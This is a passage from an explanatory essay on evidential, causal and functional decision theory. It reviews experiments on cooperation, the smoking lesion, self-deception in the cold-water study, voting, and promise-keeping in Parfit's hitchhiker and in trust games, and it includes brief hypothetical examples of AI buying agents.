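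### Experiments that vary payoffs or similarity

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation makes people cooperate more. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play a prisoner's dilemma once, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. The cooperation rate rose from 23% in the version with the lowest payoff to 60% in the one with the highest. Players' guesses about how many others would cooperate also rose, as did the guesses of people who weren't playing.

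EDT predicts this, because a higher R lowers the threshold. Nearly every other explanation predicts it too. An altruist gives up less by cooperating when R is close to T, and a conditional cooperator expects, correctly, that more people will cooperate. Psychologists have long used a "cooperation index" for these games, (R − P) / (T − S), and cooperation rises with it. The EDT threshold is 1 / (1 + index). Nobandegani and colleagues' model also predicts that cooperation rises steadily with the index, though its assumptions don't involve similarity. Varying the payoffs therefore does little to distinguish the theories.

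*The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* sets out Ilan Fischer's hypothesis of "subjective expected relative similarity". It predicts that people cooperate more as the chance that the partner makes the same choice rises and as the threshold of the game falls, and that the two effects interact. Fischer's threshold is the formula given above for EDT. The interaction makes the hypothesis distinctive. Someone who puts *s* at 0.7 should cooperate in a game with a threshold of 0.61 and defect in one with a threshold of 0.83, and general goodwill would not predict a switch at that point.

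An experiment with 504 students tested part of this. Pairs sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin. They could see each other's answers to the last six. Each student then went to a separate cubicle and played one game with the partner for money. Some students played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 1 and 20. Mutual cooperation paid about 12 more than mutual defection in one version and about 4 more in the other, which gives the two thresholds of 0.61 and 0.83.

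In the version with the lower threshold, 73.6% cooperated, compared with 43.5% in the other. After choosing but before learning the result, the students rated how closely their partner's thinking resembled their own. Among prisoner's dilemma players, 64.5% of those whose ratings fell in the upper half of the scale cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those in the lower half. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.048).

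These results fit Fischer's hypothesis but don't establish it. Because the students rated similarity after choosing, a cooperator could have persuaded herself afterward that her partner was like her. The students had also spent several minutes together, which was long enough for one to start liking her partner and, for that reason, both cooperate and rate the similarity as high. The number of visible guesses a pair shared correlated only moderately with how similar they felt (r = 0.37), so most of the feeling came from something else. The published comparison also pools the two versions of the game and so doesn't test the interaction. If the ratings are read as probabilities, their median of 0.64 across all the games means that far fewer than half of the students should have cooperated at a threshold of 0.83, yet 43.5% did.

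Strangers show the same pattern when all they know about each other is one group membership. Koch, Dorrough and colleagues had 583 members of 30 American groups, among them Muslims, Democrats and the upper class, play a one-time game for money with a member of each group. The players cooperated more with groups they saw as similar to their own in socioeconomic success and in how conservative or progressive their members were, and they expected more cooperation from those groups. They could not have been responding to a pleasant face or protecting a reputation, which rules out two of the explanations for the students' behaviour, but they could still have been acting out of kindness towards people like themselves. *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* argues from evolutionary work that similarity signals kinship and so encourages favourable treatment. Someone who feels that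 way will cooperate with similar people even if she can see their move.

Chierchia and Coricelli's *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* used some games that rewarded players for making the same choice and others that rewarded them for making different choices. When matching was rewarded, participants matched more often if they were paired with someone whose personality was similar to theirs, and whom they liked. When choosing differently was rewarded, similarity brought no improvement, and participants played safe more often than was good for them. People who expected a similar person to take the risk whenever they did would behave this way, but so would kind people who wanted to leave the prize to someone they liked, so these games don't separate kindness from expected matching either.

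Twins are the most similar partners available. In a 1999 study, Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had identical and fraternal twins play the prisoner's dilemma against their own twin, and the identical pairs cooperated more. Identical twins presumably predict each other better, but they may also care about each other more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who values her twin's payoff as much as her own should always cooperate, while one who values it half as much should defect if she expects her twin to cooperate. Greater affection between identical twins could therefore produce the result without any evidential reasoning. The twins also played many rounds, so cooperating in one round could cause a partner to reciprocate later.

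### Designs that would separate the explanations

Similarity tends to increase affection, trust and the expectation that the other player will make the same choice, so an experiment that varies only similarity can't show which of these makes people cooperate. Experimenters can learn more by removing one reason at a time. For example, Shafir and Tversky showed players the other player's move, which removes the expectation of a matching choice as a reason to cooperate.

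Experiments can separate evidential reasoning from kindness in two ways. The first is to tell participants the cooperation rate of a large group and draw each partner from it at random. A participant who believes the figure learns almost nothing about her partner from her own choice, so if she was cooperating for evidential reasons she should stop, while a kind person has no reason to. The second is to pair her with someone who has already chosen and been paid. Her choice can't affect his payoff, so kindness gives her no reason to cooperate, but her choice is still just as good evidence of his. This version is almost exactly Newcomb's problem, with the earlier player as the predictor.

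| Why a person cooperates | Other's move shown | Group's cooperation rate stated | Partner already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other player | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Stops |
| Wish to reciprocate expected cooperation | Cooperates only with cooperators | Cooperates if the rate is high | Probably stops |
| Reputation | Still cooperates if someone is watching | Still cooperates if someone is watching | Still cooperates if someone is watching |
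| Confusion about the payoffs | Probably still cooperates | Probably still cooperates | Probably still cooperates |
| Evidential reasoning | Stops | Stops | Still cooperates |

Anonymous choices would remove concern for reputation, but confusion is harder to remove and can be common. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that cooperates until the human defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Nobody gains by cooperating with it after defecting, but 52% of participants in the laboratory and 54% online did so at least once, and roughly a quarter in the laboratory and 30% online did so repeatedly. They knew they were playing a program and knew its rule, so they couldn't have been showing kindness to a person or hoping for forgiveness. A one-shot game is easier to understand, but an experimenter would still need a control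 condition, like the random wheel in the AI experiments.

Neal doubts that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is a good model of Newcomb's problem. He thinks it is closer to an "impersonal" version that he devised to connect the problem with everyday causal decisions, and that defecting is the right choice in it. He adds that the usual assumptions rule out most people's actual motives. A participant who cooperates because she cares about the other player is playing a game with different payoffs from those in the instructions, not making a mistake about evidence.

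Software agents can also be much more alike than two people can. Suppose the packaging firm and a neighbouring firm order from the same supplier during a shortage, and each has a buying agent that can order what the firm needs or pad the order. If the payoffs are $5,000, $3,000, $1,000 and $0, and both agents run on the same model with similar instructions, *s* might be 0.95. Under EDT, ordering honestly is then worth $2,850 and padding is worth $1,200. Under CDT, the agent should pad. If the firm's owner had defected against strangers, her agent couldn't infer that she would want it to defect against a near-copy, for the same reason that it couldn't infer much from her taking both boxes against a weak predictor. If she had cooperated with the strangers, the agent would still need to know whether she was relying on their similarity to her or being generous, because she may not want it to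 be generous to the firm next door.

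## Actions that signal a good outcome without causing it

Some Newcomb-like problems have no predictor or other player. In a *medical Newcomb problem*, a hidden condition such as a gene makes people more likely both to do something and to fall ill, so the act is a bad sign even though it does no harm. Nozick's story about the academic and the baseball player and the smoking lesion problem both have this form. Most people seem to think it silly to give up a harmless pleasure just because it is a bad sign. But in a 1984 experiment, students told that a change in their tolerance of cold water was a sign of a long life changed it in the favourable direction, and most of them denied having tried.

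### The smoking lesion in numbers

Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 180 smoke, and so do 120 of the other 800. That means 180 of the 300 smokers (60%) have the lesion, compared with 20 of the 700 non-smokers (3%). If 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get the cancer, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, then about 60% of smokers get it, compared with about 4% of non-smokers.

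Under EDT, a far smaller gap would be enough to make a person refrain. Let *x* be the probability that she has the lesion if she smokes, and *y* the probability if she doesn't. Her chance of cancer is 0.01 + 0.98x if she smokes and 0.01 + 0.98y if she doesn't. With smoking worth $1,000 and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000, refraining is better when

0.98 (x − y) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, when x − y > 0.00102.

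A difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in the lesion rate is enough, and here the difference is 57 points.

Statisticians call this confounding, as Sjölander points out, and they would not advise anyone to stop smoking because of it. The cancer rate would stay at 20.6% whether a health authority stopped all 1,000 people from smoking or made them all smoke. Sjölander chose the problem as his teaching example because it seems "relatively uncontroversial", unlike Newcomb's. That is his impression, not a survey result, but it matches how philosophers use the case. Causal theorists argue that anyone who would smoke should also take both of Newcomb's boxes, because the dominance argument is the same in both problems.

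### The tickle reply

Defenders of EDT can answer that an EDT agent would smoke too. The lesion has to make people smoke somehow, most obviously by giving them a craving, or "tickle". A person can notice this craving before she decides, and her decision then gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

Suppose all 200 people with the lesion have the craving, and so do 100 of the other 800. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and 30 people without the craving also smoke. The totals are the same as before.

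| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 180 of 270 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| People without it | 0 of 30 | 0 of 670 |
| Everyone | 180 of 300 (60%) | 20 of 700 (3%) |

A woman who feels the craving has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or not. The bad news came with the craving, and refraining won't undo it. In the usual terminology, the craving *screens off* the act from the lesion:

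P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving, refrain)

EDT then recommends smoking, because smoking is worth $1,000 and no longer says anything about cancer.

The reply works only if the screening is nearly perfect. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve slightly, so that 80 of the 100 people who have the craving without the lesion smoke, instead of 90. Among people with the craving, 69% of smokers (180 of 260) and 50% of non-smokers (20 of 40) then have the lesion. This 19-point gap is far above the threshold of a tenth of a point, so an EDT agent refrains from smoking even though she knows about her craving.

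A defender can reply that someone who has finished deliberating knows her craving and all the other beliefs and desires that went into her choice, and that the lesion could only have influenced a reasoned choice through them. This is fairly convincing for a person who deliberates carefully and sees her own motives accurately, but less so for one who acts on impulse or is wrong about why she acts.

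The same reply can also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor detects an inclination that the participant can feel, she can take that inclination into account, and her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Neal's conditions for the problem exclude this case, since they cover even an initial inclination to take one box. So a person who follows EDT could both smoke and take one box, as long as she can feel what the lesion does to her but can't tell what the predictor has detected.

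### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied how far people know their own motives. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it, then exercise and do it again. Before the second trial, some students were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and the rest were told that such people tolerate it less well. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students were told this was because there are two types of heart, one better than the other.

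Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed to be healthy, and most denied consciously trying to change it. The few who admitted trying were less confident that the test gave any valid information about their health.

Giving the two groups opposite information was a good precaution, because exercise, a numb arm or a wish to look tough would have moved both groups the same way. But only the students who heard that a healthy heart raises tolerance had to put up with more pain to get the good sign. For the others, the favourable act was also the more comfortable one, so their choices can't show whether they were following EDT or CDT.

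The design leaves open at least two other explanations. The students may have wanted the experimenter to think them healthy, which would be an ordinary causal reason to hold on longer. Or their expectations may have changed how the cold felt. A student who assumes his heart is good, and hears that good hearts make cold water easier to bear, may find it easier. In that case he didn't choose the sign, and his denial was accurate.

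Even if the students did try to hold on longer, EDT wouldn't have recommended it to anyone who knew he was trying. Suppose half of all people have the better heart, and tolerance naturally rises after exercise in 80% of them and in 20% of everyone else. A student whose tolerance rises without effort can be 80% confident that he has the better heart. If he held on longer on purpose, his confidence should stay at 50%, because he could have done so with either heart. Once he knows his motive, holding on longer is no evidence about his heart, just as smoking is no evidence about the lesion once a smoker knows about his craving. Tversky told the news service that people have to deny to themselves that they tried in order to conclude that they are healthier.

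The students who admitted trying to influence the diagnosis trusted it less, which fits this account. But their doubt could also have come first, because a student who already doubted the diagnosis had less to lose by admitting the attempt.

### What the students who denied it believed

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying believed they hadn't tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), the philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that many students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the hidden belief. In his view, a student's desire for a healthy heart and his belief that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one are enough to explain the change.

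Mele compares the students to a woman called Ann, who wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She enrols in law school for this reason, but believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her wish for love guides her choice even though she has no conscious or unconscious belief that it does.

Mele accepts Quattrone and Tversky's explanation of why students in the water experiment could so easily be mistaken. Most people think they can't control their heart or their pain threshold, so a student can reason that he couldn't have produced the change on purpose, since "how does one 'pull the strings'?" Mele adds that the wish to be healthy may make this thought more prominent and draw attention away from signs of effort, such as the intensity of the pain.

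On either account, the students' behaviour fits an evidential rule that most of them wouldn't have recognised as their own. This may be an implicit decision theory, but an odd one, because the rule only works while the person is unaware of following it. The students' behaviour also weakens the tickle reply as a description of real people. An EDT agent with complete self-knowledge would not hold on longer just to get a good sign, but these students apparently lacked that knowledge.

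### The voting experiment

In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that by voting she would get other like-minded people to vote. Under the other, her vote was no sign of the result. The causal effect of a single vote was the same under both, but more students said they would vote when their vote could be a sign that their side would win. Quattrone and Tversky called this mistake "the voter's illusion".

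EDT can place a surprisingly high value on voting as a sign that others will vote. Suppose a voter knows about as much about turnout on her side as she would learn from a poll of a thousand supporters. Learning that she will vote rather than stay at home should then raise her estimate of that turnout by about 0.1 percentage points, or a thousand extra votes among a million supporters. Her choice is as weak a sign of what any one supporter will do as it would be of an opponent's choice in a prisoner's dilemma with a known cooperation rate, but the small changes in probability add up over a million supporters. The benefit disappears if her voting is an equally good sign that the other side's supporters will turn out.

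Under CDT, the voter should count only her own vote, which on the usual assumptions means staying at home in a large election. Neal argues that CDT is right here, as he does for the prisoner's dilemma. Under FDT, she should also count the supporters whose decisions depend on the same reasoning as hers, and there may be far fewer than a million of them.

The students may have had other reasons. A theory in which like-minded people decide the result could have given them a sense of duty to do their share, which isn't a belief about evidence. Some may have thought their vote would influence other people, a causal mistake closer to quasi-magical thinking than to EDT. They also only said what they would do, and saying that one will vote takes no effort.

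Unlike the students in the water experiment, a voter doesn't need to hide her reason from herself. If she votes because she wants people like her to vote, they may well reason the same way, so her vote is still a sign of theirs. This is social projection applied to a whole electorate instead of one partner.

### Treating one's own choice as an intervention

In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer suggest that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. This would explain why people might ignore signs like these. When someone sets a thing's state by intervening, that state is no longer a sign of its usual cause. A barometer needle pointing to "fair" is a sign of good weather, but not if you have just pushed it there with your finger.

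Sjölander's equations make the idea exact. Write G for the lesion, A for smoking and Y for cancer, and let each ε stand for all the other influences on a variable:

A := f(G, ε_A)

Y := g(G, A, ε_Y)

An intervention deletes the equation for A, sets A to a fixed value, and leaves everything else unchanged. The lesion then no longer affects whether the person smokes, so her smoking is no longer evidence that she has the lesion. In the population of 1,000, her chance of having it is 20% whether she sets A to smoking or not smoking.

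*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support the theory. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a scenario, not the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. The other two showed that participants treated choices and interventions similarly. People who reason this way would ignore the gap between 60% and 4% in the lesion problem and would smoke if they enjoyed it.

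These results count against a simple evidential rule that applies a population correlation directly to one's own choice. They don't show that people follow CDT, because an FDT agent would also ignore a correlation like the one in the lesion case, and so would an EDT agent who knew enough about her own motives.

Treating a choice as an intervention also raises a philosophical problem, because real choices have causes. The smoker's choice still depends on her lesion, even if she leaves that out when she deliberates. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* traces the use of causal models in formulating CDT to Meek and Glymour (1994), and argues that repairing this formulation's problems leads back to something close to Lewis's version.

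Others have hoped that treating options as interventions would make EDT agree with causal dominance reasoning. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern objects that this can fail when the agent has "exotic evidence" about something that her choice helps to cause. Suppose that smoking and the lesion can each cause a cough, and that a reliable oracle tells a woman, before she decides, that she will have a cough next year. If she doesn't smoke, the lesion becomes a more likely explanation of the cough, so her choice is evidence about the lesion even if it is an intervention.

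### Why the two lines of research disagree

Whether people know the causes does not fully explain whether they act on a mere correlation. The students in the water experiment acted on one even though they had heard that the type of heart affects tolerance, which is about as explicit as the story of the lesion.

| Experiment | What participants did | What they knew about the link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
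| Cold water | Endured pain for as long as they could | Tolerance is a sign of heart type | Most changed their tolerance in the favourable direction |
| Voting | Said whether they would vote | Like-minded voters do, or don't, decide the result | More would vote if their vote was a sign of winning |
| Hagmayer and Sloman, first two experiments | Made a choice in a scenario | The causal structure | They followed the causal structure, not the correlation |

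A more plausible difference is whether participants knew that they were choosing. Someone who picks an option in a written scenario can hardly see her answer as something she discovered about herself. The students with their arms in the water were told to report a limit, so each could treat the moment he gave up as a measurement of it.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, connect the two findings by proposing that people deceive themselves when they intervene but see what they did as an observation, because the observation supports a flattering diagnosis. This should be possible only if the situation is vague enough to allow both descriptions, and their four experiments with a dot-tracking task supported this. The cold-water task is vague enough because nobody knows exactly how many seconds of cold he can bear, so a student can hold on a little longer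 and still believe that he stopped at his limit.

The account fits the voting experiment less well. Voting is a definite act, and the students knew they were deciding whether to do it. They did not need to mistake their choice for an observation, because like-minded people resemble a voter whether or not she knows why she votes. Vagueness may therefore be necessary only when an action would stop being a good sign if people knew why they were taking it.

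The experiments also differ in their stakes. The water experiment concerned the students' own health and involved real pain, while the other two asked about hypothetical situations. A cleaner comparison would keep the cold water and the story about hearts, but have half of the participants watch a clock and commit in advance to a number of seconds. If the shift towards the healthy sign depends on vagueness, it should disappear in this group. If it persisted, self-deception would be a poor explanation, and a wish to impress the experimenter or a simple evidential rule would look more likely.

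An AI agent that learns from what its principal does could pick up habits like the students'. Suppose the owner of the packaging firm reads that firms that pay their invoices early seldom fail, because firms with plenty of cash tend to pay early. She starts paying early, which costs her $300 a month in interest and does nothing for the firm's finances. Her agent can see the firm's bank balance, which screens off the payment date from the risk of failure, just as the craving screens off smoking. If the signal were her only reason, the agent should pay on the due date under EDT, CDT and FDT alike. But she might also be paying early to please her suppliers, which is a good causal reason. The agent could ask her, but if she is like the students who denied trying, she may sincerely say that she did it for the suppliers when she didn't.

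## Parfit's hitchhiker and the keeping of promises

In experiments, about three-quarters of people who promise to share money with a stranger keep the promise, even though nobody can make them. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker has to be like them, or the driver won't pick him up. Of the three theories, only FDT tells a purely selfish traveller to pay once he is safe. But the experiments suggest that many people keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, which is a simpler explanation than that they follow FDT.

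### Parfit's own case

Parfit's (1984) version of the story in *Reasons and Persons* has lower stakes than later versions. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a great reward, payable on arrival, for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", which means he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying after the ride would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver knows this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. Parfit writes that this happens to him "because I am never self-denying."

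Parfit argued that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home. In Parfit's words, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To make the decision, the hitchhiker would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, and the driver would believe this only if it were true.

Parfit was examining a theory on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, and he did not conclude that paying is rational. On that theory, the traveller should become trustworthy if he can, because trustworthy travellers get home, but paying is still irrational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this and called it "rational irrationality". His main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and the man swallows a drug that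 makes him crazy for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though it makes him act irrationally.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to pay, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Some causal theorists accept, as Parfit did, that the best plan can include an act that is not itself the best. The dispute is partly about what a theory of rationality should assess. According to Spencer, most contributors to the collection *Newcomb's Problem* hold that rationality applies primarily to choices, but Chrisoula Andreou and Preston Greene explore the view that it applies primarily to the dispositions behind them. On that view, paying can be rational because the disposition to pay is the best one to have.

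### How well the driver must read him

Later versions make the reward $1,000 and the cost of being left behind $1,000,000. Let *a* be the chance that the driver rescues someone who would pay, and *b* the chance that she rescues someone who wouldn't. The expected results are

Would pay: −1,000a − 1,000,000(1 − a)

Would not pay: −1,000,000(1 − b)

It is better to be someone who would pay when a − b > 0.001a. If the driver rescues half of those who would pay, being one of them is better as long as she rescues fewer than 49.95% of those who wouldn't.

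*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a driver who correctly identifies 70% of the travellers who would refuse to pay. A traveller who would refuse has an expected loss of $700,000. If she also recognises 70% of those who would pay, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $300,700, which is $399,300 less. GreaterWrong's online explanation of the problem, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, likewise requires only a driver who is fairly good at reading faces. She could also ask the traveller whether he has thought through what he will do in the city, and watch his expression as he answers.

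A selfish CDT agent keeps the money once he is safe, however well the driver reads faces. Before the driver judged him, though, he would gladly have signed a binding contract to pay, because it would have improved his chance of rescue.

An EDT agent also keeps the money, but only because he knows that he is safe. He would act differently if the driver had made up her mind, he hadn't yet learned her decision, and he could secretly sign an order to pay her $1,000 if he reached the city. He would sign, because signing would be good evidence that she had judged him to be someone who pays. If he waits until he can see the city, signing is no longer evidence of anything he cares about, so he doesn't sign. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because such an agent would pay to avoid learning her decision.

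An FDT agent signs in the first situation and pays in the second, but he wouldn't pay every driver. If a driver picks up anyone with an honest-looking face, and the agent was born with one, her judgement doesn't depend on how he decides, so he keeps the money.

### A taste for honesty

A traveller who minds breaking his word strongly enough doesn't need FDT to get rescued. Let *h* be the amount of money that would just make up for the shame of cheating his rescuer. At the cash machine, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing is as bad for him as losing *h*, so under CDT and EDT he pays if *h* is above $1,000. The driver sees that he will pay and takes him to the city. *h* only has to be more than a thousandth of what he would lose in the desert. For this traveller the case is no longer a Newcomb-like problem, because he pays under all three theories.

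Parfit's case works only if the traveller has little or no conscience about keeping his word. If keeping it is among the things he most wants, then on some accounts of self-interest paying isn't worse for him.

In principle, raising the reward would separate the two kinds of payer. A man whose honesty is worth $1,500 to him pays $1,000 but not $2,000. With the 70% driver, a selfish FDT agent would pay up to about $571,000. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because cheating someone out of a larger sum probably feels worse.

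### What people say about paying

Nobody seems to have polled philosophers or the public on Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many people think paying is rational, but they cite no survey.

The closest thing to a poll is a remark by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz about an undergraduate class. His students disagreed about Newcomb's problem as usual, but he noticed that few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning, which relied on the value of committing oneself to one box, also supported taking one box when both are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. Leaving a visible $1,000 behind has the same structure as paying the driver, so these students should presumably pay her too. But this was a single class, Schwarz gave no numbers, and the students reached their view while talking to their teacher. Parfit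 would also have agreed that the commitment is worth having, but he still thought the later act irrational.

### Promises in a trust game

Several experiments give people the hitchhiker's choice on a small scale. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a game once, in anonymous pairs. One player, the truster, could end the game, in which case both received $5, or trust the other player. The trustee could then keep $14 and leave the truster nothing, or take $10 and give the truster a five-in-six chance of $12 and a one-in-six chance of nothing. A truster who got nothing therefore couldn't be sure that the trustee had cheated.

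In some groups the trustee could first send the truster any message he liked. In others the truster could send one, and in the rest neither player could. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players received $7 if the truster ended the game, which makes trusting less attractive.

| Version | Trusters who trusted | Trustees who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each without trust, no messages | 56% | 44% |
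| $5 each, trustee could write | 74% | 67% |
| $5 each, truster could write | 67% | 39% |
| $7 each without trust, no messages | 23% | 25% |
| $7 each, trustee could write | 47% | 49% |

Repayment rose by more than 20 percentage points when trustees could write messages, and didn't rise when only trusters could. Of the 91 trustees who could write, 48 made a promise or some other statement of intent, and 79% of those repaid, compared with 33% of the rest. Some of that gap must exist because honest people are readier to promise. Comparing groups with and without messages avoids this problem, and shows that the chance to write changed what people did. The trustees don't seem to have repaid to impress the experimenters either. When researchers repeated the game under a double-blind procedure, which hid each player's choice from the researchers too, the results were statistically indistinguishable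 from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the repayments by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting people down relative to what they expected. Let τ be the trustee's estimate of how likely the truster thinks repayment is. The truster then expects $10τ on average, and a trustee who keeps everything feels guilt worth γ × 10τ dollars, where γ measures how sensitive he is. He repays when

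14 − 10γτ < 10, that is, when γτ > 0.4.

When γ is 0.6, he repays only if he thinks the truster sees more than a two-thirds chance of repayment. On this account, a promise works by raising the truster's expectation of repayment, which increases the guilt the promiser would feel for not repaying.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg paid trustees for accurate guesses about what trusters had expected. In the $5 version with messages from trustees, those who repaid guessed 73% on average, and those who kept the money guessed 45%. The same pattern appeared in all five versions. But the intention to repay may produce the higher guess, because someone who means to repay may assume that others expect it.

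### The promise or the disappointment

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs by computer, and most promised each other to share. A random draw then made one member of each pair a dictator, who faced the trustee's choice, now in euros, while the other had no decision to make. Vanberg then gave half of the dictators a new partner from another pair. The dictators knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know whether they had been switched. Partners who had received a promise therefore expected about the same whether it came from the dictator or from someone else.

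| A dictator who had promised to share now faced | Dictator's estimate of the partner's confidence, from 0 to 1 | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|
| The person he had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone who had received a promise from another person | 0.76 | 54% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

The estimates hardly differ between the first two rows, but the rate of sharing was 19 points higher when the promise was the dictator's own. We would not expect this gap if people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others. Dictators who had promised nothing shared a little over half the time. So about half of these students would have shared anyway, roughly another fifth shared because they had given this particular person their word, and about a quarter broke their promise.

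Expectations can still matter. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) used an unreliable random device to change what promisers thought the other person expected, and this significantly changed how the promisers behaved. They propose that people feel guilty about letting someone down mainly when their own promise raised that person's hopes, which would explain both this result and Vanberg's. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) instead varied the chance of a switch between 25% and 75%, which changes how much the recipient of a promise should expect. Their main results agreed with Vanberg's.

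Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa point out in *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2021) that Vanberg's students exchanged promises, which is closer to an informal agreement than to the single message in the California game. Hitchhiking falls somewhere in between, since the traveller makes a promise in return for a ride, but the driver makes no promise that the traveller has to rely on later. One-sided promises did win trust in the 2021 paper's version of the trust game, played by 226 students in Rome, where trusters took the risk 76% of the time after a promise and 49% of the time otherwise.

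Ismayilov and Potters ran an experiment and argue that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that trustworthy people are just more likely to promise. That can't be the whole explanation of Vanberg's result, because he switched partners at random and compared dictators who had all promised. But it would be enough for the driver, who only needs the promise to be a sign that the traveller will pay.

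Vanberg's game also bears on decision theory because it has no predictor, so the recipient couldn't reward a dictator for being the sharing type. Under both CDT and EDT, a dictator who cared only about money would keep the 14 euros. FDT might recommend sharing if she thought that her partner reasoned exactly as she did, because either of them could have been the dictator, and a procedure that shares is worth 10 euros on average to each, against 7 for one that keeps everything. But a partner she was switched to was just as likely to reason as she did, so FDT doesn't explain why dictators treated the person they had made a promise to better than a stranger with the same hopes.

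### Whether strangers can do the driver's job

The driver needs to distinguish people who will pay from people who won't, and Charness and Dufwenberg's figures show how well trusters did this with only a written message. In the two versions where trustees could write, trusters trusted 36 of the 52 trustees who chose to repay (69%) and 18 of the 39 who chose to keep the money (46%). Without messages, they trusted 41% of those who chose to repay and 38% of those who chose to keep the money, as one would expect if they were guessing. Nearly all of the improvement came from the $7 version, in which trusters had more reason to be careful.

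A tenth of a point is enough in the desert, but a difference of 23 points wasn't enough in the laboratory because the stakes were much closer together. Trustees who repaid would have earned more on average than those who didn't only if trusters had trusted them at least 1.8 times as often in the $5 version, or 2.3 times as often in the $7 version. The actual ratios were about 1.05 and 1.95, so those who didn't repay earned more in both.

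These trustees had to choose before they knew whether the truster had trusted them. Their choice was therefore closer to the ordinary Newcomb's problem than to the hitchhiker, and EDT could have recommended repaying too. But a trustee who cared only about money and correctly judged how well trusters could predict trustees would have kept the money under all three theories. Some trustees may have overestimated the trusters, but a preference for honesty explains the repayments without assuming that they did.

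People are somewhat better at predicting one another face to face. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each player then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted their choices. People whom a partner expected to defect defected at about twice the overall rate. Many predictions were still wrong, but the players had spent less time together than a driver and a hitchhiker would while crossing a desert.

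In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people clips from a television game that ends in a kind of prisoner's dilemma and asked how likely each player was to cooperate. On average, the estimates were 7 percentage points higher for players who cooperated than for those who didn't. If a driver were only 7 percentage points more likely to stop for a traveller who would pay than for one who wouldn't, being the kind who pays would still be worth nearly $70,000 to the traveller.

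Some of the 7 points came from cues unrelated to the player's reasoning. The observers correctly expected women to cooperate more often. A driver who trusts women more than men isn't responding to how this particular woman will decide, so under FDT that part of the driver's accuracy gives the woman no reason to pay. The observers also trusted players who volunteered a promise, which is more like reading a decision. A driver's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether FDT would recommend paying.

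### Promises when the stakes are large

Laboratory players give up about four dollars to keep a promise. Much more money was at stake in the final of the British television show *Golden Balls*, where jackpots averaged over $20,000. Two contestants talked, and then each secretly chose to split the jackpot or steal it. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) found in *Split or Steal?* that contestants split 53% of the time.

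Contestants cooperated most often when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, even if it would have seemed large elsewhere. They weren't noticeably more likely to split when their opponent seemed likely to split, so the wish to return expected cooperation doesn't explain much of the splitting.

In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder found that contestants who made conditional or implied statements about splitting were less likely to split than those who plainly committed to it. This fits a dislike of lying, since a contestant who says only that she'd love them both to go home happy can steal and tell herself that she never lied.

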